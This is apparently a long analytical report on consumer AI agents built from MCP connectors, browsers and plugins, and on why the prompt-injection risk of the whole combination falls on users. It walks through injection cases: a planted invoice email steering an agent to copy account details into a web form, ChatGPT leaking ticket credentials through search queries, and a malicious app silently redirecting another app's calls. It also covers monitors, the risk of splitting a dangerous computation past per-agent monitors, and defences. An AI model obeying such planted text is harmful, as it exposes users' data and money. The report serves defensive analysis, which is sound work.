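# End users as the integrators of consumer AI agents, and as bearers of the remaining prompt injection risk

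## What a user puts together when setting up an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act for a person. It can search a mailbox, open web pages, fill in forms or change files, whereas an ordinary chatbot only writes replies. The big consumer assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, become agents as soon as a user connects an account to them. The developer supplies the model and the application, and the user chooses which accounts the agent can reach, which add-ons it can call, and which of its actions need approval.

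Those choices affect security because an agent reads text written by strangers. Someone who plants instructions in an email or on a web page may be able to get the agent to do something its user never asked for. This attack is called prompt injection, and the harm it can do depends heavily on what else the user has connected.

### The loop, and the text inside it

A language model by itself only produces text. The product the user talks to, here called the host application, turns the model into an agent by giving it a list of tools and running a loop. The model reads the user's request and writes either an answer or a call to a tool, such as a search of the mailbox for the word "invoice". The host application carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reads this longer input and writes either another call or an answer, which ends the loop.

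An AI agent is vulnerable to prompt injection because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the body of a stranger's email all reach the model as text in one long sequence. A well-written database program treats whatever a customer types in the "name" field as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model has no such fixed boundary between data and commands. It has to infer from wording and context which sentences carry the user's authority, and an attacker words the planted text to cause a mistake.

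OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the attack to phishing, but aimed at the model instead of a person. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones and runs monitors that look for attacks, but it described robustness to them as "a hard, open problem". In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight, and one of them contains text that gets the agent to find bank statements in the mailbox and share them with the sender. The user had given the agent access to the whole mailbox for a harmless purpose, and the attacker used that access. OpenAI therefore advises users to make narrow requests, because a broad one such as "take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for planted text to pass as part of the task.

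An injected action is one that the agent takes or proposes because of a prompt injection. The term includes proposed actions because the host application may still block them or ask the user first.

### A mailbox, a browser and a notes server

Over a few months, a person who uses Claude on a laptop might connect a mailbox, turn on web browsing, and later install a small program, written by a volunteer, that lets the agent work with their notes.

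The user connects the mailbox through a connector, a link that gives the agent access to an outside account or service. The user opens a directory inside Claude, picks the mail service, reads a description, clicks "Connect" and signs in to the mail account. Anthropic warns at this point that the user is granting permission to access and potentially modify data in the service. Claude generally gets the same access to the account as the user.

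Most connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for linking AI applications to tools and data. In the MCP specification, the AI application is the host, and servers supply it with data and tools (a "client" inside the host handles each link). A program that offers tools in this way is a tool server. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* gives the example of a calendar server, which might offer separate tools to retrieve, create and edit events. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Claude's directory listed over 950 servers, and millions of people used them every day.

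Setting up web browsing takes even less effort. The user installs an extension from the Chrome Web Store, signs in and opens a side panel next to the page, after which the agent can read and click through websites. This gives the agent access to the web as a whole rather than to a particular service, and anybody can publish on the web.

The notes server is the least familiar of the three and the most like assembly work. It is a local tool server, meaning that it runs on the user's own computer. Until recently, installing one required people to edit configuration files and resolve conflicts between software versions. Anthropic described such servers as "largely inaccessible to non-technical users" when it introduced a packaged format for them. Now the user downloads one file, double-clicks it and presses "Install".

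Setting up a server of this kind can now take little technical knowledge. Bockelie's *Semantic Notes Vault MCP* is a free plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, with about 32,000 downloads. To set it up, the user drags a file onto Claude's desktop application and pastes in an address and a key. Bockelie tells newcomers to MCP, "You don't need to understand it to use this". The plugin gives an agent eight tools, and the one for handling files covers 13 operations, including reading, creating, moving and splitting notes. Bockelie also built in a read-only mode and lists of folders to allow or block, and left web access and the running of commands off by default. Users have to set these controls themselves, even though they have been told they don't need to understand the protocol.

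A server does not have to run on the user's laptop or appear in any directory. To add a remote server, the user types its name and web address into a form, then signs in if the server requires it. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, this can connect Claude to arbitrary services that Anthropic has not verified.

### Connecting, permitting and approving

During setup, the user makes three kinds of decisions, which are easy to confuse because the products often present them within a few seconds of each other.

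Connecting a service determines what the agent can access. The user typically sees a sign-in page and then a list of requested permissions. The mail provider displays the list, but whoever built the connector chose which permissions to request. The user may not be able to approve only some of them. For Google services, OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users to press "Select all". They can connect fewer Google apps, but they must approve every permission requested for each app they connect. Someone who wants the agent to read mail but never send it may therefore have to grant both permissions and restrict sending some other way.

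That somewhere else is the standing permission, a setting that approves future actions in advance. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- "Always ask", where ChatGPT asks before it reads from the app or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions", where it reads freely and asks before making changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions", where it goes ahead with whatever counts as low-risk, and riskier actions may need confirmation or be refused.
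- "Allow all actions", which OpenAI labels as carrying elevated risk and offers only for some individual apps and accounts.

Claude's browser extension has a comparable choice for each website, "Always allow actions on this site". With that setting on, the extension still asks before downloading a file, granting an authorization or entering potentially sensitive information into a page, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. For connectors, Anthropic lets users block individual tools, so someone who wants Claude to read mail but not send it can switch off the sending tool. Lowering a standing permission doesn't disconnect the account, which in ChatGPT stays linked until the user disconnects it.

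The remaining decision is whether to allow a single action that the agent proposes. The user makes it in a confirmation dialog, which appears before the action runs. In ChatGPT, this dialog is a card that describes the app and the proposed action, with buttons such as "Deny" and "Allow once". Some cards also have an "Always allow" button, so a user who only meant to have one email sent can grant standing permission with one click. OpenAI offers this button on eligible personal accounts, which have no administrator, but not to members of workplaces that manage their accounts centrally.

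The separation is clearest for plugins that can trade assets. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* treats installing the plugin, authorizing the provider, confirming a transaction and executing it as separate steps, so a user who lets an agent see a brokerage account has not yet allowed it to sell the assets there.

Many people now see fewer of these dialogs than they would have a year ago. In an October 22, 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start with an automatic reviewer, a model or classifier that allows or blocks the agent's actions, instead of asking the user to approve each one. Users can switch back to manual approval, or to a mode called "Skip all approvals", in which actions run without any review. Users who never open the menu keep the default without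 having chosen it.

### One errand, twice

After connecting the mailbox, browser and notes server, the user asks the agent to find the plumber's invoice, look up the firm's office hours on its website, and add the amount and due date to the household note.

The agent searches the mailbox, reads the invoice, and finds the opening hours on the plumber's website. It then calls the notes server, finds the household note, adds a line, and reports back. If the user has allowed reading in advance but not changes, one dialog appears before the agent edits the note. The dialog shows the change the user asked for, and they allow it.

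Suppose an attacker has sent the same person an email containing the word "invoice", and the agent's search returns it along with the real one. Part of the message tells AI assistants that handling invoices normally includes looking up the account details in the user's notes and entering them on a certain web page. If the model treats this as part of its task, it calls the notes server, receives the details, opens the page and submits them. It then finishes the original task and correctly reports the plumber's due date, so nothing in the answer looks wrong.

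The attack may fail at several points. Anthropic's list of things Claude must not do in the browser includes following instructions found in emails or web pages, and the model may well recognize the message as an attack. An automatic reviewer may block the submission. If the host application treats the account details as sensitive, it should ask the user before the agent types them into a page. But the user's protection would then depend heavily on that dialog. OpenAI's description of its approval card mentions the app and the proposed action, but not the text that prompted the action. A user who expects the agent to be working on an invoice would see a request about an invoice, which may not look suspicious.

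Each added part in this example worked properly. The mail connector returned messages that matched the search, the notes server returned a note, and the browser submitted a form. The danger grew when the user installed the notes server. Until then, the planted email could have exposed only the contents of the mailbox. Afterwards it could expose the notes as well, although the mail connector and the browser had not changed. The software developer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

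### Who signs for the whole

Factories have long built dangerous machines out of bought parts, and they have a settled way of deciding who is responsible for the result. A packing station might combine a robot arm, a gripper and a light curtain, each from a different supplier. The light curtain is a row of beams that stops the arm when a person reaches through. Even if all three products are excellent, the station's safety depends partly on how far the curtain stands from the arm, and no supplier can work out the right distance alone. A common calculation multiplies the speed of an approaching person, taken as 1.6 metres per second, by the total time the system needs to stop. If the curtain, the controls and the loaded arm together take half a second, the curtain has to stand at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for a hand reaching in. A heavier gripper can lengthen the stopping time,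 which makes the old distance too short even though the curtain still works perfectly.

An integrator is whoever combines components into a working system and so decides which combination has to be safe. Under European machinery law, the supplier of an incomplete machine, such as a bare robot arm, states which safety requirements the arm meets and that nobody may put it into service until the finished machine has its own declaration of conformity. The integrator, who completes the machine, signs that declaration, even if they built the machine for their own use.

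The signature should be backed by an argument. Engineers call this argument a safety case when it is structured, supported by evidence and meant to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, each with its support. Some claims are about a single part, such as "the curtain detects a hand". The composition claim, which matters most here, is about the parts together. For an agent, it would be that the model, host application, connectors and tools are acceptably safe in the combination actually used. Even a good safety case leaves some residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures. For example, somebody may climb over the fence. The integrator is expected to know about this risk and warn the operators.

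The person with the mailbox, the browser and the notes server has done one part of the integrator's job by choosing the combination. They have not measured the risk or signed anything, and no one has asked them to. In a company, someone else might have reviewed the combination. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, for example, ordinary members cannot add custom connectors, and an owner of the organization's account can block whole groups of actions for everyone. On a personal plan, the user is also the owner and administrator.

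Some components come with a label or rating. Anthropic labels a connector "Verified" after testing its tools for quality and compatibility and checking it against the directory's policy, but says this "isn't a security audit", and the developer can change the tools afterwards. "Community" means that Anthropic has screened the connector but not reviewed it in depth, and "Custom" means that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it. Obsidian's plugin directory, where the notes server comes from, has its own ratings, and it rates Bockelie's plugin "Satisfactory" for review. *MCP Tools*, a more popular plugin by jacksteamdev for the same purpose, has 90,000 downloads but is rated "Caution" and is no longer available. Each label or rating covers a single component and doesn't account for what else the user has installed.

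The companies are fairly open about the remaining risk. Anthropic concedes in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* that its measures against prompt injection reduce the danger but "cannot eliminate it", and the permissions guide advises users to supervise closely when money or important files are involved. Privacy International objects that this leaves people to watch over tools marketed as able to work unattended, and wants the industry to settle who bears the risk before it sells them.

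Nobody could test every combination of servers individually. The 950 servers in Claude's directory alone allow more than 142 million different sets of three, not counting servers from outside the directory or changes to settings. A provider might still argue that every combination is safe by showing that the host application stops dangerous data flows no matter what the user connects. It is unclear who, if anyone, has claimed that the combination of mailbox, browser and notes server on this one laptop is safe.

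## Why approved parts do not add up to a safe whole

The argument that nobody makes the safety claim for the whole combination, and that this gap tends to land on the user, has five steps:

1. The harm an injection can do depends on the combination of what the agent reads, what it can reach and what it can send.
2. A safety case for the product in actual use therefore needs a composition claim.
3. In products that accept outside tools, the user picks the combination.
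4. The model provider and the tool vendors argue only for what they have tested.
5. So either nobody makes the composition claim, or it falls to the user.

The claims about harm and safety cases hold for any agent that sometimes obeys planted text. The claims about users, providers and vendors describe how companies build these products today, and may not hold for products built differently.

### Private data, outside text and a way out

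Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives the best-known account of why combinations matter. An attacker can use an agent to steal data only if the agent has all three parts of the trifecta: it reads content written by strangers, through which the attacker can reach it, it has access to private data, and it can send that data out.

The three tools on the laptop supply these parts unevenly:

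| Tool | Private data | Text from outsiders | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail connector | Yes | Yes, anyone can send an email | Only if the sending tool is on |
| Browser | On sites where the user is signed in | Yes | Yes, through a form or a web address |
| Notes server | Yes | Only if the notes contain copied text | No, web access is off by default |

If the sending tool is on, the mail connector has all three parts of the trifecta by itself, since it provides private data, text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. If the user has switched sending off, turning on browsing supplies the missing way to send data out. The notes server only adds more private data.

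In the errand with the planted email, the mailbox search puts the attacker's text into the model's input, and the call to the notes server then adds the account details. The browser is still available, so a single form submission is enough to send those details to the attacker.

Limiting what each tool can do gives only partial protection. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a test of ChatGPT's research mode at a time when OpenAI accepted custom connectors only if they offered exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". That kept out tools that change or delete data, but a search query still sends data to whoever runs the server. The blogger connected an issue tracker and a test server, and planted instructions in the server's tool description and in the tracker's tickets. ChatGPT then sent sensitive details from the tickets to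 the test server as search queries, in one case combining a service's name and its credentials from several tickets. An old test injection, left in a ticket from an experiment on a different agent, also led ChatGPT to look for a way to post on Slack.

An attack can do harm without stealing data. Willison (2025) reports a proposal by Tim Kellogg to label a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and to avoid combining red and blue tools. The mailbox and the notes server already break this rule. A planted email could get the agent to replace the plumber's account number in the household note with the attacker's, and the user would later pay the attacker, even though no data had left the laptop.

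The danger can change even when the tools stay the same. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant whose owner lets it send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected "send your calendar" gives the attacker nothing they couldn't get by requesting a meeting. But if the assistant later holds a password reset code from another task, an injected "also include the reset code" exposes something that no meeting request would have revealed.

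In a blog post about its own standard, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project likewise concludes that a tool for searching email is neither safe nor dangerous by itself, because the risk depends on the whole session. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also call for evaluating privacy across the entire application and list compositional security among the field's open problems. A safety case made up only of claims about single tools would leave out the session as a whole, which determines how much harm an injection can do.

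### Many combinations, fewer dangerous ones

Ten connectors can form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 1,023 non-empty sets. In May 2026, *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) counted 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory, up from 122 in December 2025. Those apps can form 393,828 pairs.

Numbers like these don't measure danger. Suppose that four of the ten connectors only hold private data, three only bring in text from outsiders, and three only send data out. No pair can then contain the trifecta, but 36 of the 120 triples do (4 × 3 × 3), and so do 735 of the 1,023 sets, because large sets usually include something of each kind. A reviewer who tested all 45 pairs would find nothing wrong, but one who knew what each connector does could identify the unsafe sets by checking for at least one connector of each kind.

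*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this. Its model consists of capabilities and rules of the form "whoever has all of these also gets that". If capabilities *a* and *b* together give a forbidden capability *f*, and this is the only rule, then {*a*} and {*b*} are each safe but {*a*, *b*} is not. Spera admits that the counterexample is simple and that computer scientists have long known of similar effects. The more useful result is that every subset of a safe set is also safe. Every unsafe set therefore contains a minimal unsafe set, which becomes safe if any one member is removed. In the ten-connector example, the minimal unsafe sets are the 36 triples.

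Checking one user's set is also quick. A program can start from the connected capabilities, apply the rules until nothing new appears, and see whether it has reached anything forbidden, in time proportional to the size of the rule list. Spera classifies the problem of recognizing a minimal unsafe set as coNP-complete, meaning that no fast method is likely to exist, but this looks like a mistake. A program can run the same quick check on the set, and then once more with each member removed, to confirm that the full set is unsafe and that removing any one member makes it safe. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets may take very long, since there can be exponentially many.

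The result depends on someone having written down the right rules. A missing rule makes a dangerous set look safe, and attackers look for interactions that nobody has thought of. The model also leaves out protective components, whose removal can make a real system less safe. Spera found that 42.6 percent of the multi-tool task records in two public datasets contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common in ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how many are harmful.

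### Guarantees that depend on the neighbors

A standard way for engineers to reason about parts that rely on each other is to write down, for each part, an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. In one example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the guarantee is that an agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit, and the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information.

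If *A* is the assumption and *G* the guarantee, the developer has shown only that *G* holds if *A* does. To combine two components, somebody also has to show that each one's assumption still holds while the other is running. Neither developer can do this alone, because the assumption concerns something the other one built.

The notes server returns any note the agent requests. This is safe if the agent is acting on the user's behalf. The mail connector can change that while working as its developer promised, by returning a stranger's message that matches the search.

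A malicious component can deliberately interfere with a trusted one. Wang and colleagues found that connected apps in ChatGPT share one chat context without isolation. They had one app silently add an instruction to use Osaka instead of Tokyo when the user asked for hotels. ChatGPT then passed Osaka to an honest hotel app, which searched there. The attack worked on six ChatGPT models. Two undocumented settings made it worse, one by giving the message the same priority as OpenAI's own instructions and the other by hiding it from the user. OpenAI reviews apps before publishing them, but some apps compose such messages while running, so reviewers cannot tell from the code what those apps will send. Willison notes a more direct version with MCP servers, in which a malicious server overrides or intercepts calls meant for a trusted one.

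Guarantees about separate parts can hold for the whole under certain conditions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) packages tools into modules, each with a formal description of what it may change, including what may change while it is idle. Its composition theorem states that the modules' separate guarantees carry over to the whole if running one module never causes changes in another that the other module's description rules out. A payment module and a booking module can then be combined without a new proof for every pairing. But someone still has to check this condition, and keeping the modules' records separate doesn't ensure that it holds. For instance, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while a booking is under way, and the payment module's description must allow for that.

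Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show what goes wrong without such a condition. Suppose there are two types of agent. A sender transmits its own number and stops. A receiver runs a dangerous program if it gets its own number and otherwise stops. Each is harmless alone, and a sender and receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match. No authority could keep a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both are on it. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both would have to be on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 would have to be on it for the same reason. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 would both be approved, even though together they run the dangerous program.

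This rules out a perfect list, but the authority could still use a stricter one that refuses every receiver, which would also ban many safe pairs. Franco and Gershenson show that even this may not be enough, because two agents can split a dangerous computation so that neither ever requests a dangerous program. Separate monitors, each watching one agent, would let both halves through. A monitor watching both agents would have the information it needed, but might still face a hard computation. Their other theorems show that no algorithm can decide the safety of every possible agent, and that even with bounded memory the worst cases are intractable. These results don't rule out easier cases, and a mailbox, a browser and a notes server with accurate labels may be quite easy to judge.

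### Who knows enough to make the claim

To argue that a combination is safe, somebody has to know what is in it, how the parts behave and what an attacker might try. No party is strong on all of these:

| Party | What is connected | How the parts behave | What attackers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes, if they remember it all | Names, descriptions and listed permissions | Usually little |
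| Provider of the model and host application | Yes, the host application holds the list | Its own parts well, others' mostly from their developers' statements | A good deal, from tests and incidents |
| Tool vendor | Its own tool | Its own tool well | Mostly attacks on its own tool |

The user chooses the combination of apps, but often not for the task at hand. Once a user connects a ChatGPT app, it is available in every later chat, and according to Wang and colleagues, the model may call it even if the user hasn't added it to that chat. So an app the user connected for a holiday last spring can still be part of the combination when they ask about an invoice. Connectors can also change after the user has approved them.

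Vendors and providers mostly test one component at a time. A provider can also test its model in a sample of popular combinations of components, but the results support claims about other combinations only if there is some further reason to think they behave alike.

The combination of tools would hardly matter if the model reliably resisted injections no matter which tools it had, but a low failure rate on known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist an attacker who adapts. Willison argues that catching 95 percent of attacks is a failing grade in web security, because attackers keep trying until something gets through. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives some support to this. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against an email assistant less than 1 percent of the time, while an automated search that kept rewriting the context around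 the request, such as who seemed to be asking and on what authority, succeeded 96.7 percent of the time.

### The host application could check the combination

Based on the table, the host application is the obvious candidate to check combinations of tools. It has the list of tools and carries out the calls, and a check of the kind Spera describes would take it almost no time. The user would then not have to work out that a mailbox and a browser complete the trifecta.

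Host applications lack trustworthy labels for tools. MCP lets a tool's developer state whether the tool only reads data, can make destructive changes, or interacts with the outside world. The specification treats these statements as hints, because a malicious server can describe itself as read-only and then delete files. Many servers have no labels. The default is to assume the worst about an unlabeled tool, and a host application that followed this default would have to treat many ordinary setups as dangerous. In March 2026, five proposals for further labels were open, including one on trust and sensitivity written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI. With better labels, a host application could mark a session as tainted once the agent had read outside text, and then apply stricter approval rules.

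In some cases, the provider of a host application also doesn't need to rely on vendors' labels. It can tell that a web browser reads pages from strangers and can send data out, however the browser is labeled. Providers can therefore make at least a partial claim about the safety of the combination, and not making one is largely a choice. The argument's last step is better read as a description of current products than as a limit on what companies could do.

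### Rules that hold for any combination

A stronger reply is that nobody needs to assess combinations at all if the host application enforces limits on data flows. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs:

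- The agent picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results.
- The agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text.
- Separate models each read one document and return only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no.
- One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads the untrusted text and passes back references that the planner cannot open.
- The agent writes a program that does the work, with untrusted text going in only as data.
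- The system deletes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed.

All six designs give up some usefulness, and some leave gaps. If the plan is to email today's schedule to the boss, text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can still change the email's contents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Willison adds that these designs don't help people who combine tools themselves, which is true of a user acting alone. But vendors can still help such people, contrary to Willison's conclusion, because the company that makes the host application controls the agent's loop and can put a rule there.

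Dongol proves that one such rule works, and a computer has checked every step of the proof. The rule, called a fence, permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys planted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing more than they would have learned from the imaginary agent. With the fence in place, every plan is secure in this sense, provided that each injection makes only one call and that the schedule of when the model obeys planted text is fixed in advance.

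The theorem doesn't depend on which tools the user has connected, which an answer to the counting problem requires. But it has seven conditions about the surrounding system. A trusted program must carry out the plan, and all calls and all untrusted reads must pass through the monitor. The attacker must not be able to notice refused calls, observe the agent's inner workings or write to sources that the plan treats as trusted, and a new session must erase what the model retained from the old one. A browser that bypasses the monitor violates these conditions, and so does a "trusted" calendar that accepts strangers' invitations. The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, which is how the ordinary agent loop works.

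The fence would also make the plumber errand harder. The agent would lose its browser when it read the invoice, before it had looked up the office hours. It would have to look them up in a new session, with nothing carried over from the email.

Ciliberto and colleagues avoid some of this drawback by limiting outcomes. Their system requires the agent to attach to each tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call complies with an agreed contract. In a travel example, the contract caps spending at 2,000 euros and allows a passport to be sent only to the consulate. When an attacker plants an email asking for the passport to be sent to another address, the system refuses the call without having to recognize the injection. The guarantee holds even for a hijacked or malicious agent, but it depends on accurate descriptions of the tools and on a contract that matches what the parties meant. Consumer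 connectors don't come with such descriptions, and a person who binds their own assistant has to set the limits, perhaps with the help of a reviewed template.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that tracks who authorized an agent's action and where its data came from. In one example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet record. Reading the file and writing the record are both routine, but the value is a secret credential. The gate relies on declarations written by an operator, such as a company's administrator. On a personal laptop the operator and the user are the same person, so the user would have to write the policy or accept somebody else's. The gate also refused at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, and it did not stop an attack that rewrote the data before sending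 it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give an informal argument that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If an email says that the department head has approved a refund, an agent with no way to verify this must either sometimes refuse genuine approvals or sometimes accept forged ones. Even so, an enforced rule that a passport may go only to the consulate stops every attempt to send it elsewhere, including the rare legitimate one. The trade-off means that somebody has to decide which useful actions to give up, and a provider who decides for everyone will get it wrong for some users.

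### What a click says

It is also doubtful that users take on the composition claim in any strong sense. Unlike the integrator who signs for a packing station, a person who connects a notes server is only saying that they want the agent to work with their notes. They may not believe that the combination is safe, or have thought about it at all. It seems that usually nobody makes the composition claim, and the user bears the loss if something goes wrong. Connecting the server may count for more under a contract or in court, but it would still not be evidence that the combination is safe.

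Approving an individual action can be more informative, depending on what the person approves. Dongol compares two versions of an email assistant. In the first, Alice's approval of a reply permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever it sends. An injected call can run first, use up the approval and send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply Alice wanted. In the second, the approval covers only the exact message, so an injected call goes through only if it sends that message. Even with this version, an attacker who can time the replies may learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

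Connecting a tool is much less specific than either. Yet according to the Model Context Protocol project, most host applications treat a server as trusted once it is installed, and make no finer distinctions. The product then treats a user's decision to get help with their notes as a judgment that the server is safe.

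## Surveys of the connectors and add-ons that users install

A host application that trusts a server once the user has installed it also trusts any changes the developer makes to that server later. The fullest count of such changes comes from PromptArmor, a security company that sells connector monitoring to businesses and so benefits if the numbers look alarming. For *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, the company tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them, or 37 percent, changed in some way.

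| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed what inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding their own instructions to the model's input | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the address they communicate with | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for making changes | 21 |

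A permission scope is a named permission that the connected service grants, such as reading files or deleting them.

The title's figure of one change every nine minutes comes to about 6,700 changes in six weeks, but the categories that PromptArmor lists add up to about 3,900, so the figure must include other events. Nearly two thirds of the connectors didn't change at all, while the one for Datadog, a service that monitors software, changed 310 times.

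The 37 percent figure may understate the share of connectors that changed among those listed for the whole period. PromptArmor describes the 2,517 as already live, but the two catalogues together held only 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. Many of those it tracked were probably added partway through and had less time to change. Even at 37 percent, someone with three connectors would have a 75 percent chance that at least one would change in six weeks, if connectors changed independently. Well-known connectors may change more than average, since Slack, GitHub and Dropbox were all among those that changed most.

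### Eight tools in May, 24 in June

Suppose a user connected Dropbox in mid-May so that an agent could find old documents. At the time, the connector offered eight tools, three of which could change something. By the end of June it offered 24. Ten of these could change something, and four were marked "destructive", meaning they could delete or overwrite data. If a stranger now shares a document containing planted text, the user could lose files, a risk they had little reason to consider in May.

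Rewriting a tool's description can change what the agent does without giving it any new abilities, because the model uses the description to determine when to call the tool. PromptArmor's example is a description that changes from "do not call when data is sensitive" to "call every time". In a file connector, a similar edit could lead the agent to open private documents during unrelated tasks. Changing a tool's inputs affects what data the agent hands over. A tool that used to require an email address might start requiring a name, a postal address and a phone number.

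The Dropbox connector also began adding instructions to the model's input. ChatGPT had just introduced a field for this, and connectors quickly adopted it. The instructions can affect what the agent does with other tools. For instance, the Aleph connector instructs agents to call its feedback tool whenever a tool gives wrong or incomplete results, and the feedback could contain whatever the user was working on. A person who lets an agent use a service has not clearly agreed to let the service instruct the agent.

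The number of permission scopes listed for Dropbox went from zero to eight. The connector could already make changes in May, so it presumably had some permissions that its listing didn't show, and part of the increase may just be better labeling. But the general trend is clearly toward broader access. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* announced new actions for these apps, including some that make changes, and included a notice to administrators that some of the actions involved updated scopes.

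### Which changes lead to a new request

Of these changes, a new scope is the most likely to bring the user back to a consent screen, because the connected service has to grant it. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* explains that if a tool needs a permission the user hasn't given, the server can refuse the call, and Claude then asks the user to authorize the connector again. A new tool that works within the existing permissions doesn't cause this refusal, so a developer who requests broad permissions at the start can add many tools later without the user seeing another request.

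| Change | Claude | ChatGPT, personal account |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | No request, available at the next connection | No user step described, available once approved |
| New description or inputs | No request, available at the next connection | No user step described, live after automated checks |
| New permission scope | Request when a tool needs it | User may have to authorize or reconnect |
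| New server address | Old address stays in use until the user removes and re-adds the connector | Developer has to contact OpenAI |

Anthropic lets developers change a listed connector's tools without resubmitting it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* also said there was "no scheduled re-review". A reviewer has to approve edits to the tool names on the directory page, so a user who checks the directory may see an old list of tools while the agent is using a new one. Anthropic advises users to "monitor for unexpected changes in tool behavior", which is hard to do without a notice that anything has changed.

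OpenAI checks more, scanning each published server daily and releasing eligible changes after automated checks, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*. New tools stay unavailable until approved, and if a check flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old description. But OpenAI gives the approval, and the process doesn't include asking the person who connected the app.

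OpenAI's rule used to be stricter. According to a reply in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, any change to the tools or their descriptions had to go through a new submission and review. If that rule still applied in May and June, OpenAI had reviewed many of the ChatGPT changes that PromptArmor counted. But the review fixed only the list of tools. Calls still went to the developer's live server, as a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* points out, so a developer could alter what a tool did without changing its description.

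Requiring users to reconnect an updated app is also a poor substitute for asking them to approve the changes, because someone reconnecting an app to get it working again is unlikely to compare the old tools with the new ones. In *MCP App updates / notification*, the developer Shay-NoodleSeed complained that users had to reconnect an app after each new version but weren't told, so the app seemed broken. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states more broadly that current host applications don't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

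Companies that use ChatGPT get much better controls than individual users do. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps using a "frozen" copy of a custom server's tools until an administrator reviews an update. On Enterprise and Edu plans, new actions start switched off, and the administrator sees what has changed in the old ones. For apps that support it, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* also lets administrators decide in advance whether to enable all new actions, only those that read, or none. So OpenAI already knows how to stop an old approval from covering new tools, and it could offer something similar to individuals.

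The user's standing permissions still apply to new tools, so an agent set to ask before making changes should ask before it uses a new deletion tool. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies* page for developers, MCP tools require approval by default so that newly added ones don't run without it. A user who has pressed "Always allow" in ChatGPT has less assurance of being asked, because OpenAI says that the button covers "supported future actions" but not whether those include actions of tools that didn't exist when the user pressed it.

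### A second AI behind the connector

A user can also misjudge a connector that hasn't changed. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 probably call another AI service to answer some requests. The share of tools that probably do so is much smaller, about 5 percent (386 of 7,517), because many of those 189 connectors have only one or two such tools.

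One of the five tools in Zoom's connector searches the user's meetings with queries in ordinary language. PromptArmor warns that a query containing sensitive data may go from Claude to Zoom, and from there to any of twelve companies that process data for Zoom's AI. The user chose to connect Claude to Zoom but has probably never heard of those companies.

### What independent researchers have counted

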